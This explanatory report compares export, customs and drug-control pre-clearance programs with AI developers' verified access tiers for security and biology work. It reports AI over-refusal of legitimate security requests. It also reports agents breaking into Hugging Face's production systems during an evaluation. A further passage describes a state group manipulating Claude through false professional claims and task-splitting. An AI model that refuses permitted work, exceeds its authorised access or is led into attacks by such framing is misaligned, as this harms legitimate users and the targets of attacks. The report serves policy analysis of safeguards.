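# Validated end-user and trusted-customer programs as templates for verified AI access tiers

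## What does it mean to clear a customer in advance?

Pre-clearance means approving a customer in advance for a class of transactions instead of judging each one separately. Export authorities pre-clear foreign factories that buy sensitive equipment. Customs authorities pre-clear traders, and drug regulators approve the pharmacies, doctors and wholesalers that handle controlled medicines. Since 2025, AI developers, the companies that train AI models and control access to them, have begun to do something similar. They vet a security firm or a life-science laboratory, then relax some of the safeguards that apply to everyone else.

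The older programs have run for about twenty to fifty years, long enough to show where they fail. A single request shows most clearly why AI developers wanted similar programs.

### One request, two senders

A company hires a penetration tester to break into its systems so that it can repair the weak points before someone else finds them. Suppose a tester and a criminal both read about a newly published flaw in popular web software. Each asks an AI model, in the same words, for a proof of concept, a small program that shows an attacker could exploit the flaw. The tester wants to check that a client's repair has worked, while the criminal wants to break into companies that have not made the repair yet.

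OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes almost exactly this case. It compares responses to the same prompt on accounts that differ only in what OpenAI knows about them. The prompt asks for a proof of concept, with the exploit, for a flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. It includes two links but doesn't identify who is asking. On an ordinary account, the request is flagged as a possible security risk, or the model declines to write the exploit and offers safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. On an account that OpenAI has vetted, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on.

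*Dual-use* things, which are useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes, are common outside security too. A laboratory has to grow a pathogen to develop a live vaccine against it. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine designer needs the answer, but someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system might need it too. Whether an answer does harm depends on who asked and why, which the text of the question doesn't show. An attacker can also split a plainly harmful question into several that look innocent, so a filter that checks for alarming questions may never detect the attack.

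Reading the request more carefully might still help. Developers do most of this reading with *safeguard classifiers*, automated systems that flag or block risky requests to a model or its answers. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) tested how well current classifiers sort security requests. They gave ten models 430 tasks built on known vulnerabilities, with each task written as a request to explain the flaw, to prove that it is real, and to exploit it. Three security experts graded how much each proof of concept would help an attacker. The researchers then counted the explanations and the low-graded proofs of concept as safe, and everything else as risky.

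Five of the seven closed models, which users can reach only through the developer or its partners, refused every risky request but also refused 28 to 62 percent of the safe ones. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download, refused almost nothing and succeeded on 59 to 64 percent of the risky tasks that the researchers could check. Of the closed models' refusals, 99.5 percent came from the developers' filters rather than the models themselves.

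Saebo and colleagues also gave each model a single score by adding the share of safe requests it answered to the share of risky requests it refused, then subtracting one. A model that sorts every request correctly scores 1, and a model that answers everything scores 0. The best of the ten models scored 0.724, slightly lower than the 0.733 scored by a simple rule that answers every request for an explanation and refuses every request for a proof or exploit.

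Classifiers will presumably improve, but even one with a perfect score on this test would put the tester and the criminal in the same category, because the experts graded the requests and not the people who might send them.

### What a stated profession is worth

A tester can say that she is a tester, but an AI agent may be unable to verify it. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) posed as a Wikipedia security engineer and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to test the site's new login system. It refused on the ground that it could verify neither the job nor the permission. It was right to refuse an impostor, but it would presumably have refused a real Wikipedia engineer too.

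A smarter model would still have this difficulty. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) tested a related claim by telling several chatbots that the user was their developer. ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen and Mistral all replied that they could not verify this from the conversation alone. They have no employee records or credentials to check. Anyone can type such a claim, so if it worked for testers, criminals would use it too.

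Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude to target roughly 30 organizations, with a handful of confirmed break-ins. The operators got Claude to help by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and presenting the work as defensive testing. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own.

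If models have learned to distrust claims of authorization, they may refuse honest users who make them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 21.8 percent of the prompts that mentioned the user's authorization or the competition, and 11.6 percent of the others. Because people may mention their authorization mainly when they ask for something sensitive, the researchers rephrased the refused prompts without it. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent, so most of the gap seems to come from the claim itself.

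Those models were from 2024, but the newer ones that Saebo and colleagues tested are no better at using such claims. The researchers put one of four introductions before the same tasks, including one saying that the user was carrying out a penetration test for a client. Three of the five models hardly changed. Claude Opus 5.5 answered fewer safe requests (between 37.0 and 50.7 percent, down from 53.4), and GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky ones. Stating a role did not lead any model to answer more safe requests without also answering more risky ones, which is what an honest user would want.

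Developers look for evidence outside the conversation that is harder to fake. An applicant to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* shows a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organization adds its legal name, address and registration number, and a penetration testing firm that wants wider access must show evidence such as a recognized accreditation. Wybitul estimates that basic identity checks cost less than two dollars per user. Anthropic attaches the result to the account, so the model no longer has to judge whether the person typing sounds like a professional.

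Verifying a customer's profession also has limits. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed that two of the companies he had broken into had also paid him bug bounties, of $2,000 and $5,000. Bug bounties are rewards that companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. If the claim is true, he was both a tester and a criminal, and had a genuine record of reported flaws to show a reviewer. A gatekeeper therefore has to consider the *end-use* (what someone finally does with the item or capability) as well as the *end-user* (who that someone is).

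### Judging the sale or judging the buyer

An exporter who wants to ship a controlled item usually applies for a license for that transaction. An official decides after considering the item, the end-user and the end-use. Under a standing approval, the authority examines the buyer thoroughly once, and later shipments of the agreed items go ahead without a new application.

With individual licenses, an honest customer waits for approval on every order and cannot be sure the next one will be approved. The gatekeeper spends much of its staff time on buyers who have never caused problems, but it gets new information each time, and a wrong decision lets through only what that license covers. Under a standing approval, the customer discloses a great deal at the start, then keeps records and accepts inspections. The gatekeeper avoids repeated reviews, but a wrong decision now covers everything the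 customer receives until someone notices the mistake.

A standing approval costs less than reviewing every transaction when *n*(*c* − *m*) > *V*, where *n* is the number of transactions, *c* is the cost of reviewing one, *m* is the cost of monitoring each one after approval, and *V* is the cost of vetting the customer at the start. Standing approval therefore suits frequent buyers better than occasional ones. The US export authority, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), likewise states in its *Validated End-User Program FAQs* that the firms that gain most are those that regularly order dual-use items.

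That inequality leaves out risk. If a wrongly approved customer completes *k* transactions before anyone notices, and each does harm *h*, the total harm is *kh*, compared with *h* for a single mistaken license. Limiting the harm then depends on keeping *k* small. This is already hard with shipments of equipment, and it is harder with AI because transactions can happen much faster. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic recorded several operations per second at the peak.

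The comparison with licensing is also imperfect because a licensing officer knows who the buyer is, whereas a classifier on an ordinary account has little information besides the conversation. A developer that offers verified access finds out who the customer is and stops treating every sensitive request as if it came from a stranger, but it still checks requests. OpenAI still blocks vetted users' requests for help with credential theft or attacks on other people's systems. In its published example, the model refused to run the exploit against a live address for the vetted user who had received it. Only a more permissive model, for users who had passed stronger checks, ran it.

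Without such a program, an honest customer can be refused help with legitimate work. Saebo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's own agents, during a security evaluation, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked leading models to help with its defense, but they refused critical parts of the work, so it switched to open-weight models. An attacker can make the same switch and has more time to plan it.

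Developers can relieve some of this by tuning their classifiers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards handed almost all biology questions to an older and weaker model. Anthropic later rewrote the rules, which cut these handovers by about 85 percent, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*. The change let through everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, though Anthropic said it would open them to vetted researchers. Tuning works for requests that only look dangerous, but when a request really is dual-use, the developer needs to know something about the customer.

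Wybitul argues that if developers require verification only for requests they would otherwise refuse, no user loses an answer they can get now and some gain one. That is right about convenience, but the safety of this approach depends on how many bad actors pass the checks. Wybitul simply assumes that developers can make the checks strict enough to deter nearly all of them. OpenAI claims less for its own program, telling applicants in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect identity and use checks to prevent all misuse.

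### Four kinds of program

A *validated end-user* (VEU) is a foreign company that the US Commerce Department has approved to receive listed controlled items without individual licenses. The department created the program in 2007 for civilian high-technology trade. A company without this status can still buy these items, but its suppliers have to apply for licenses.

An *authorized economic operator* (AEO) is a company that a customs authority has certified as compliant and secure. In return, its goods face fewer checks at the border, though customs officers can still open any container.

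A *registrant* is a person or firm that a regulator has registered to handle a controlled substance. In the United States, the Drug Enforcement Administration registers these handlers, which range from manufacturers to local pharmacies. There is no slower route for those without a registration, so an unregistered pharmacy may not dispense opioids at all.

AI developers offer *access tiers*, levels of model capability or of relaxed safeguards open only to users who meet set conditions. OpenAI's program for security work is now called Daybreak, and Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program. Users without approval can still use the ordinary models, but according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on those models block most cyber work.

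### The parts of an approval

Approving a customer under any of these programs requires settling the same six things, however different the programs look. The table compares an export program with an AI program.

| Part | VEU status, according to BIS | Cyber Verification Program, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A named company, at listed addresses | A named individual or organization |
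| For what | Listed items only | Listed models, with the cyber safeguards relaxed and all others in place |
| For which uses | Civil uses | The customer's own security work; work for clients needs separate approval |
| Under which conditions | Records, and on-site reviews by US officials | Account security, and retention of data unless the customer has an exemption |
| For how long | No time limit | No expiry date stated |
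| How it ends | The government may amend or revoke it at any time | Anthropic may narrow or withdraw it at any time if it sees violations of its policies |

The first three parts set the limits of the approval. *Diversion* occurs when an item or capability passes from an approved user or use to an unapproved one, even if no one intends harm. A VEU that moves a machine from a listed factory to an unlisted one has broken the rules, even if it owns both. Anthropic likewise does not let an approval carry over from one of a company's accounts to another, and a firm that uses its access to serve clients without permission can lose that access.

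A cruder way around vetting is to steal a customer's credentials. In one case that Anthropic describes, criminals stole an API key, the credential with which a customer's software calls a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. More careful vetting of the key's owner would not have prevented this, but a condition on how keys are used might have limited it. Members of the Cyber Verification Program who use API keys must replace them at least every seven days. That rule would have cut the three weeks to one, unless the criminals also stole the next key.

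The last two rows matter more than their short entries suggest. An expiry date forces a *revalidation*, a repeat check that the customer still meets the conditions. For example, a doctor's registration with US drug regulators lapses after three years unless the doctor renews it. Without an expiry date, a recheck happens only if somebody notices a reason for one. After a recheck, the gatekeeper can choose *suspension*, which withdraws the approval temporarily, or *revocation*, which withdraws it permanently.

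## How does the US Validated End-User program work?

A chip factory in China continually buys machines, spare parts and software from American suppliers, and US law requires an export license for many of these purchases. Once the factory is a validated end-user, a supplier can ship the listed items as soon as an order arrives, according to *Validated End-User Program*, a page on BIS's website in 2013.

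BIS sets out the procedure in section 748.15 of the Export Administration Regulations and in several supplements. In this example, which uses the procedure as of May 2026, a company owns two memory-chip factories in China and wants validated end-user status for one of them.

### The application

The company applies to BIS, either directly or through a supplier. The US government can also propose a company, which is free to decline. An applicant unsure of its case can send a draft first, and BIS will comment on it.

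In the application, the company gives every name it trades under and the street address of every site it has in China, including sites for which it is not requesting items. It describes its owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any relationship with a government or military organization. It lists each item it hopes to receive, with its export classification number, technical parameters and intended use. If it plans to send any items on to another country, it names the destination. It also explains how it will keep records of what it receives and what happens to those items.

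Someone with the authority to bind the company then signs a statement. The signer acknowledges that diversion is illegal, promises to respect the limits on use and to keep records, and agrees that US officials may inspect the site. BIS treats everything in the application as a continuing statement of fact, so the company has to report changes promptly, such as a new joint venture with a military supplier, even if the application is still pending.

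### The vote

The End-User Review Committee decides on each application. The Department of Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, other agencies. It has 30 calendar days to decide after its members receive the complete application, not counting time spent waiting for more information from the company.

BIS publishes the criteria without weights or a pass mark. The committee considers whether the company has engaged only in appropriate uses, whether it has complied with US export controls, and whether it could meet the program's conditions. It also examines the company's relationships with other firms, its plans for future technology, and how the host government runs its own export controls. The committee decides case by case whether it needs to visit the factory before approval.

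Approving a company or adding an item to an existing approval requires a unanimous vote. Removing a company or an item requires only a majority. If the four departments are the only members voting, any one of them can block an approval, but removal takes three votes, so a company can stay on the list even when two departments want it removed. A department that disagrees with the outcome can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, as it can with a disputed license.

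If the committee refuses an application, the refusal creates no new license requirement, and the company can still receive items under individual licenses. The company can also ask the committee to reconsider if it has new information. A refusal therefore leaves the company little worse off legally, which matters because the program is voluntary and applicants have to disclose so much. However, officials will presumably remember those disclosures when they review the next license application.

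### What an approval covers

An approval names the company, the country, the eligible sites, and the items each site may receive. The entry for Applied Materials (China), the Chinese arm of an American maker of chipmaking machines, shows how specific BIS can make an approval. Depots in Shanghai, Beijing, Wuxi and Wuhan may receive listed equipment, materials and software. A site in Xi'an may receive all of that plus technology for developing or producing certain equipment. The company's Shanghai headquarters may receive only the technology.

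BIS can also limit the technical performance of the items it approves. Boeing's composites plant in Tianjin may receive certain machine tools if their accuracy is no better than 13 microns (0.013 millimeters). A more precise tool would need its own license.

BIS excludes all items that it controls for missile-technology or crime-control reasons. The crime-control category includes police equipment. Validated companies in China may use the items they receive only for civil purposes, while those in India, the only other eligible country, may also use them for military purposes. Companies in both countries must avoid the activities that part 744 of the regulations restricts, such as work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

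A validated company may use or consume an item, such as a process chemical, at its approved site, but it needs BIS's authorization to transfer the item. BIS gives standing authorization only for transfers to another validated company's approved site in the same country, and only if that company's entry also lists the item. The factory in the example could sell a used etching machine to a validated company in the same country whose entry includes such machines, but it would need a license to send the machine to its own second factory.

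The program's conditions on an item end if the United States stops requiring a license for it, but the company is still responsible for any earlier violations.

### Records, reports and visits

Before its first shipment, a supplier must obtain the company's written certification about end-use and compliance. It must then notify the company in writing of what it ships under the authorization, either for each shipment or for several at once. These notices matter because a factory may receive some parts under the VEU authorization and others under ordinary licenses, and the company must be able to tell them apart to know which conditions apply to each.

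Re-exporters, which send US-controlled items to validated companies from a third country, report to BIS every February on the quantity, value and classification of everything they sent to each company in the previous year. BIS does not require the same annual report from every validated company in the general program, but according to its guidance, it often makes regular reports a condition of an individual approval.

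Officials review the records periodically, with no fixed interval, and can ask to do so on site. In China, an on-site review depends on more than the company's consent.

### Early doubts about inspection

BIS created the program in June 2007, in a rule that also tightened controls on exports to China. The rule, *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007), introduced a license requirement for items in about 20 product areas, from lasers to underwater systems, when the exporter knew they were for military use in China. After receiving 57 comments totaling more than 1,000 pages, BIS cut the list of covered items from the 47 classification numbers it had proposed to 31. The VEU authorization made trade easier for companies that could show a purely civilian record, because the government wanted to increase sales to civilian companies in China without helping the Chinese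 military.

BIS made companies in India eligible in October 2007. At first they faced the same restriction to civil uses as companies in China. The restriction was still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), but BIS has since dropped it for India.

To separate civilian from military customers, officials need some way to see what happens inside a factory. For exports under license, the United States relied on a 2004 understanding with China's commerce ministry about end-use visits. The 2007 rule required exporters to obtain a statement from the ministry for most licensed exports worth more than $50,000, which BIS expected to make such checks easier. A validated company agrees to inspections in its application, but US officials also need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a factory in China.

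The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in a 2008 report that the Commerce Department suspend the program in China until the US and Chinese governments had agreed on how on-site reviews of validated companies would work.

BIS's guidance answers part of the criticism. Between 2007 and 2010, BIS and other agencies met with validated companies and visited their facilities, so visits were evidently possible. BIS also says that it regularly consults the Chinese and Indian governments. But it doesn't report how many visits took place or what they found, and the guidance, last updated in 2017, describes none after 2010. BIS also doesn't say how much notice a company gets. With a few weeks' notice, a company that had moved a machine to an unapproved factory could move it back before the visit.

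The program has remained small. BIS removed some companies in December 2024, leaving eight, and there is no sign that the program became a normal way of buying American technology. With so few participants, officials could in principle get to know each one well, an advantage that an AI developer vetting thousands of researchers won't have.

### How Samsung and SK Hynix lost their status

In October 2022 BIS introduced broad license requirements for exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean companies with large memory-chip factories there, received a waiver. A year later BIS made the arrangement more lasting by updating their entries on the VEU list, according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily (2025). BIS said it had worked closely with South Korea's government on the change, which was meant to keep its controls from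 disrupting chip supplies.

BIS had designed validated end-user status to save paperwork on items that a company could already receive under individual licenses. From 2023 it also protected an ally's factories from US restrictions on China's chip industry. This made the status much more valuable to the companies that held it, but also easier to attack as special treatment.

On August 29, 2025, BIS announced that it would remove three companies from the validated end-user list: Samsung China Semiconductor, SK hynix Semiconductor (China) and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian). SK Hynix had bought the Dalian factory from Intel earlier that year, so all three factories had South Korean owners. The law firm ArentFox Schiff says in *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China* that the affected factories also include one with a Taiwanese owner. That was chipmaker TSMC's factory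 in Nanjing, which the published notice does not mention.

According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS to Revoke VEU Status for China Facilities* (2025), BIS called the program a "loophole" because it let certain foreign firms send chipmaking equipment and technology to China without a specific license. This is an odd reason, since the program's purpose is to let approved firms avoid specific licenses. The formal notice, BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), gives no reason beyond the committee's decision and contains no finding that any of the companies had broken a condition. As far as the published record shows, the only change was in the government's view of whether foreign-owned chip factories in China should have the privilege.

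China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, said that the United States was acting out of selfishness and had "turned export controls into a tool". The ministry is not neutral, but a validated company could reasonably share its concern, because the company can keep every promise in its application and still lose its status after a change in policy.

The notice appeared in the Federal Register on September 2 and took effect on December 31, which gave the companies and their suppliers 120 days to apply for licenses. They had no chance to comment before the decision because the law exempts export control rules of this kind from the usual consultation.

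BIS expected the removals to lead to 1,000 more license applications a year and estimated the extra paperwork at 495 hours, or about half an hour per application. Few companies would seek validated status just to avoid that paperwork. The estimate leaves out the officials' time, the factory's wait for each decision and the risk of a refusal. A missing part can stop a production line, and an hour of lost production costs far more than an hour of paperwork.

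The case for going back to licenses is that they let officials treat a spare part differently from a machine for a new production line. BIS said in August 2025 that it intended to approve what the factories needed to keep operating, but not equipment to expand them or upgrade their technology. At the end of December, Reuters reported that the US government had given Samsung and SK Hynix annual licenses to bring chipmaking tools into their Chinese factories during 2026. An annual license covers many shipments, as the old status did, but it expires after a year.

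Five companies were still on BIS's list in May 2026. Four are in China: Boeing's composites plant and the local arms of chip designer AMD and equipment makers Applied Materials and Lam Research. The fifth is General Electric's research center in Bangalore. All five have American names, and none of the entries covers a chip factory.

The list still includes an office for Lam "c/o Intel Semiconductor (Dalian)", inside the factory that lost its own status. A supplier can therefore send Lam certain parts at that address without a license, while the factory needs licenses for its own orders. This is not necessarily a way around the removal, because the items must be for Lam's own use unless BIS allows otherwise. It does show why officials who remove one customer should check whether other approvals cover the same site.

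### Approving a data center

In October 2024 BIS opened the program to data centers abroad that want advanced American AI chips. The owner of a chipmaking machine normally uses it, but a data center rents out its chips to customers who may be in another country. Officials who approve a data center's operator therefore also need to know about its customers.

The new authorization therefore required much more of applicants than the old one, which BIS renamed the general authorization. Under the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), an applicant had to list its current and potential customers unless a law prevented it. It also had to describe its dealings with organizations on US restricted lists, the physical and digital security of each site, its system for logging activity, and how much computing power each use would need. The applicant's government had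 to give the United States assurances about safe and secure use. Once approved, the operator would report twice a year on its stock of chips, its use of computing power, and its customers. BIS acknowledged that the barriers to entry were higher than in the general program (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

In January 2025, BIS (2025) split the authorization into two versions as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to control exports of AI chips worldwide. A company from the United States or a close ally could seek a universal authorization to build data centers in most countries, while a national authorization covered one country at a time.

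Both versions limited computing power. For national authorizations, BIS measured it in total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An operator could install chips with a combined TPP of up to 633 million in a country in early 2025, and the limit would have risen to about 5.1 billion in 2027. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the limit would have grown from about 40,000 H100s to about 320,000. A universal operator could place no more than a quarter of its AI computing power outside the United States and its close allies, and no more than 7 percent in any country outside that group.

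The security conditions required an accredited outside assessor to certify the data center each year against the US government's standards for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems. Server rooms could not have windows. The operator needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time, and it had to vet everyone who could enter unescorted. If it stored the weights of an advanced AI model (the numbers that make up the trained model), it had to keep them on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave those devices over any connection. An applicant for national status also had to explain how it could show that its chips were still in the approved country, for example by measuring how long signals took to reach secure servers nearby.

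There is no public sign that anyone used the authorization. In May 2026, 19 months after BIS created it, BIS's list had no data center entry. BIS could still have approved an operator, since an operator could show suppliers its approval letter before BIS updated the list. But operators had little reason to apply, because few companies would rebuild their security to meet conditions that the government had abandoned. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a long period of uncertainty about which parts of the rule still applied.

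BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026. That rule created the universal and national versions of the program, so their future is doubtful at best. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also deleted the export classification for AI model weights. Several of the security conditions applied only to weights in that class, so those conditions would no longer apply to anything, even if they stayed in the regulations.

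### Renting chips instead of buying them

The rule that rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule takes another approach to the problem of remote customers. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could therefore rent one in a third country. The data center authorization allowed BIS to forbid such rentals as a condition of approval, but this would not have bound operators in countries where the chips needed no license, because they had no reason to seek approval.

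Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. The restriction no longer depends on whether the operator has joined a program. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a total TPP of 12 million, which is only about 760 H100 chips. BIS adds linked data centers together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work among them. Operators that already provided this much computing power to such companies have 90 days to obtain a license.

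BIS also began to require licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. It exempts chips for companies with headquarters in the United States if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. In these five countries, the location of a company's headquarters now partly replaces the vetting required by the 2024 authorization. An American operator in Malaysia can receive chips without first submitting a customer list and a security plan to a committee. This is much quicker than applying, but BIS can infer little about who rents the chips from where the operator has its headquarters.

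A validated operator would still have to obey the new limit on Chinese customers, as the American operator does. BIS put that limit in part 744 of the regulations, and under the May 2026 text a validated data center may not use its chips for any activity that part 744 restricts. A validated operator could therefore still need a separate license to rent 1,000 H100s to a company from Shanghai.

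## How do customs authorities certify trusted traders?

The main US trusted-trader program has almost 11,000 members, while BIS's validated end-user list includes only a handful of companies. Customs officers can't open every container, and for most shipments they know little beyond the paperwork, the route and the names of the companies that handled the goods. They can better choose which ones to inspect if someone has already checked some of those companies.

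In June 2005, the World Customs Organization (WCO), an intergovernmental body of customs authorities, adopted the SAFE Framework, a set of common standards for how customs authorities cooperate with one another, with businesses and with other government agencies. The WCO wanted to deter terrorists from using cargo, secure tax revenue and speed up honest trade. In 2007 it introduced the authorized economic operator (AEO) program, the part of the framework that deals with individual companies.

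An AEO opens its compliance record, accounts and security to inspection, and promises to keep them up to standard, in return for fewer checks and faster release. It gives up more privacy than an ordinary importer but gains less than a validated end-user, because it must still declare its goods, pay duty on them and obtain any license they require. A mistaken AEO approval therefore weakens one of several checks, unlike a mistaken VEU approval, which removes the main check.

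### The two kinds of EU status

The European Union adopted a new Union Customs Code in September 2026. The code is in force, but its changes will take effect gradually, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point* (2026). The Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026), which the member states' governments agreed in August, keeps the AEO program and tightens its supervision. Detailed rules made under the 2013 code continue to apply until the European Commission replaces them.

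A company can apply for AEO status for customs simplifications (AEOC), for safety and security (AEOS), or for both. Every applicant must meet three criteria, which closely follow those in *Regulation (EU) No 952/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), the previous code:

- It has no record of serious crime connected with its business, and no serious or repeated breaches of customs or tax rules. The new code adds breaches of other laws that customs officers enforce, such as product safety rules, if customs knows about them.
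- It controls its operations and the flow of its goods closely, and keeps records that customs can check.
- It is solvent enough to meet its commitments.

Each kind of status adds one criterion and brings some benefits of its own. The table follows the European Commission's *Authorised Economic Operator (AEO) programme*.

| | Customs simplifications (AEOC) | Safety and security (AEOS) |
|---|---|---|
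| Extra criterion | Competence in customs work | Suitable security measures |
| Main benefit | Easier access to simplified procedures | Recognition by countries that have an agreement with the EU |
| Advance notice | Of checks under customs law | Of physical checks for safety and security |
| Shared benefits | Fewer checks, priority when customs does check, and the option to request a location | The same |

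According to Finnish Customs' *What is required of the AEO?*, an applicant must show competence through either at least three years of practical experience in customs matters or completed training in customs law. The security criterion covers buildings, access controls, the handling of goods, staff, and how the company identifies its business partners.

Advance notice of an inspection is an odd privilege for a security program to grant. It lets a company plan around the delay, but it could also warn a dishonest employee that officers are about to open a container.

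Customs has up to 60 days to decide whether an application is complete and then normally 120 days to rule on it. If it misses the deadline, the applicant may treat the silence as a refusal and appeal. Once one member state has approved a company, customs authorities in all the others must recognize the status without examining the same criteria again. Companies could otherwise apply wherever officials are most lenient, so the Commission directs each applicant to the country where it keeps its main customs accounts and carries out at least some of the work.

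### Monitoring, suspension and revocation in the EU

EU customs decisions normally have no expiry date, but the new code requires customs to monitor every AEO in depth, with a visit to its premises, at least every three years. The Council added this rule because an evaluation and the EU's Court of Auditors had found that national practices differed and monitoring was weak. If a company has been established in the EU for less than three years, customs must also monitor it closely during its first year as an AEO.

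Between visits, the company must maintain internal controls that can catch irregular transactions, and it must promptly report anything that might affect its status.

If an inspector finds that a certified warehouse has stopped checking truck drivers' identities, customs can suspend its status while the company fixes the problem. The company has to state what it will do and how long that will take. Customs can also suspend a company when it suspects grounds for revocation but doesn't yet have enough evidence. A company that knows it will temporarily fall short, perhaps because it is moving to a new building, can request its own suspension.

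If the warehouse never resumes the checks, customs must revoke or amend the approval. Revocation normally takes effect on the day the company receives the decision, but in exceptional cases customs can delay it by up to a year to protect the company's legitimate interests. It normally doesn't affect goods already under a customs procedure. A company faces *annulment*, which cancels the approval from its first day, if it obtained its status with information it knew, or should have known, was false and the true facts would have changed the decision.

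Before any such decision, customs must normally tell the company its reasons and give it time to respond. It can skip this step if, for example, a safety threat requires it or a warning would harm a fraud investigation. The final decision must state the grounds and explain how to appeal. Samsung and SK Hynix had none of these protections when BIS removed them from the VEU list. Customs can suspend a company first and settle the facts afterward, as long as one of the grounds for suspension applies, so hearings need not stop a gatekeeper from acting quickly.

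### Letting customs into the company's systems

The new code creates a *Trust and Check* trader status. Mondaq's *EU co-legislators agree on UCC proposal* describes it as a more advanced tier that will exist alongside ordinary AEO status.

An applicant must have carried out customs operations regularly for at least two years, and customs authorities examine its data from the previous three years. The applicant must meet both the competence and the security criteria. It also needs an electronic system that gives the authorities data on the movement and compliance of its goods, as close to real time as technology allows. Where relevant, the authorities can also see its accounting system, transport records and logistics tracking.

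In return, customs can let the trader perform certain controls itself and release its own goods. This is a much larger privilege than a lower chance of inspection, so customs supervises the trader more closely. It must visit a Trust and Check trader at least every two years, and must suspend one that takes part in fraud connected with its business. If a member state fails to deal with a suspect trader, the new EU Customs Authority can check the company and recommend suspension or revocation. The Commission can then order the member state to act. The Council wanted to prevent one lenient country from giving such traders access to the whole EU.

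With continuous data, customs should catch problems that a visit every two or three years would miss, provided it has enough people or software to examine the data. But the EU's central customs data hub, through which traders will share much of this information, does not have to be fully operational until February 2034.

### How the American program works

The United States started its own program before the WCO wrote its standards. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) created the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT) in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, and Congress put it into law in 2006. According to GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026), importers make up 30 percent of CTPAT's members. Trucking companies, foreign manufacturers, customs brokers, shipping lines and ports can also join. CBP said members handled more than 51 percent of US cargo imports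 by value in fiscal year 2023.

Members must meet minimum security criteria in 12 categories, including risk assessment, container seals, cybersecurity, and pest control. CBP adapts the criteria to each type of business. For example, sea carriers on high-risk routes need outside audits of their ships' security practices at least five times a year.

An applicant first submits documents showing how it meets the criteria. If a CBP specialist accepts them, the company enters Tier 1 as a *certified* member and can receive conditional benefits before anyone has visited it. OpenJurist's *6 USC 965* then requires CBP to validate the company's practices on site, including at appropriate foreign locations in its supply chain. CBP should do this within a year of certification where practicable. A company that passes enters Tier 2 as a *validated* member. Tier 3 is for companies whose security exceeds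 the minimum.

CBP's Automated Targeting System gives each arriving shipment a risk score, which officers use to decide what to inspect. As a member moves up the tiers, CBP may lower the scores of its shipments. Members may also get faster lanes at land borders and seaports. The Tier 3 provisions published by GovInfo allow a further cut in the score, fewer examinations, priority when an examination does take place, and faster release at every level of terrorist threat. The law only lists benefits that CBP *may* give, and it does not guarantee a particular inspection rate.

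Federal law also requires CBP to revalidate Tier 2 and Tier 3 members at least once every four years. With almost 11,000 members, that could mean about 2,700 visits a year. CTPAT had 157 employees in July 2025, including headquarters staff, so each would have to handle about 17 revalidations a year, in addition to new applications and investigations. The actual numbers are somewhat lower because some members are still in Tier 1.

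CBP has fallen behind on validation before. GAO's 2005 report *Cargo Security* found that by November 2004 CBP had certified 4,153 companies but validated only 409, so nine in ten certified companies had a status based on paperwork. A first tier based on documents is useful while companies wait for a visit, but the wait has to be short.

### When one country accepts another's approval

Under *mutual recognition*, one customs authority accepts another's approvals and gives the approved companies some of the benefits that its own members receive. A manufacturer that ships to several countries may then avoid undergoing the same inspection in each.

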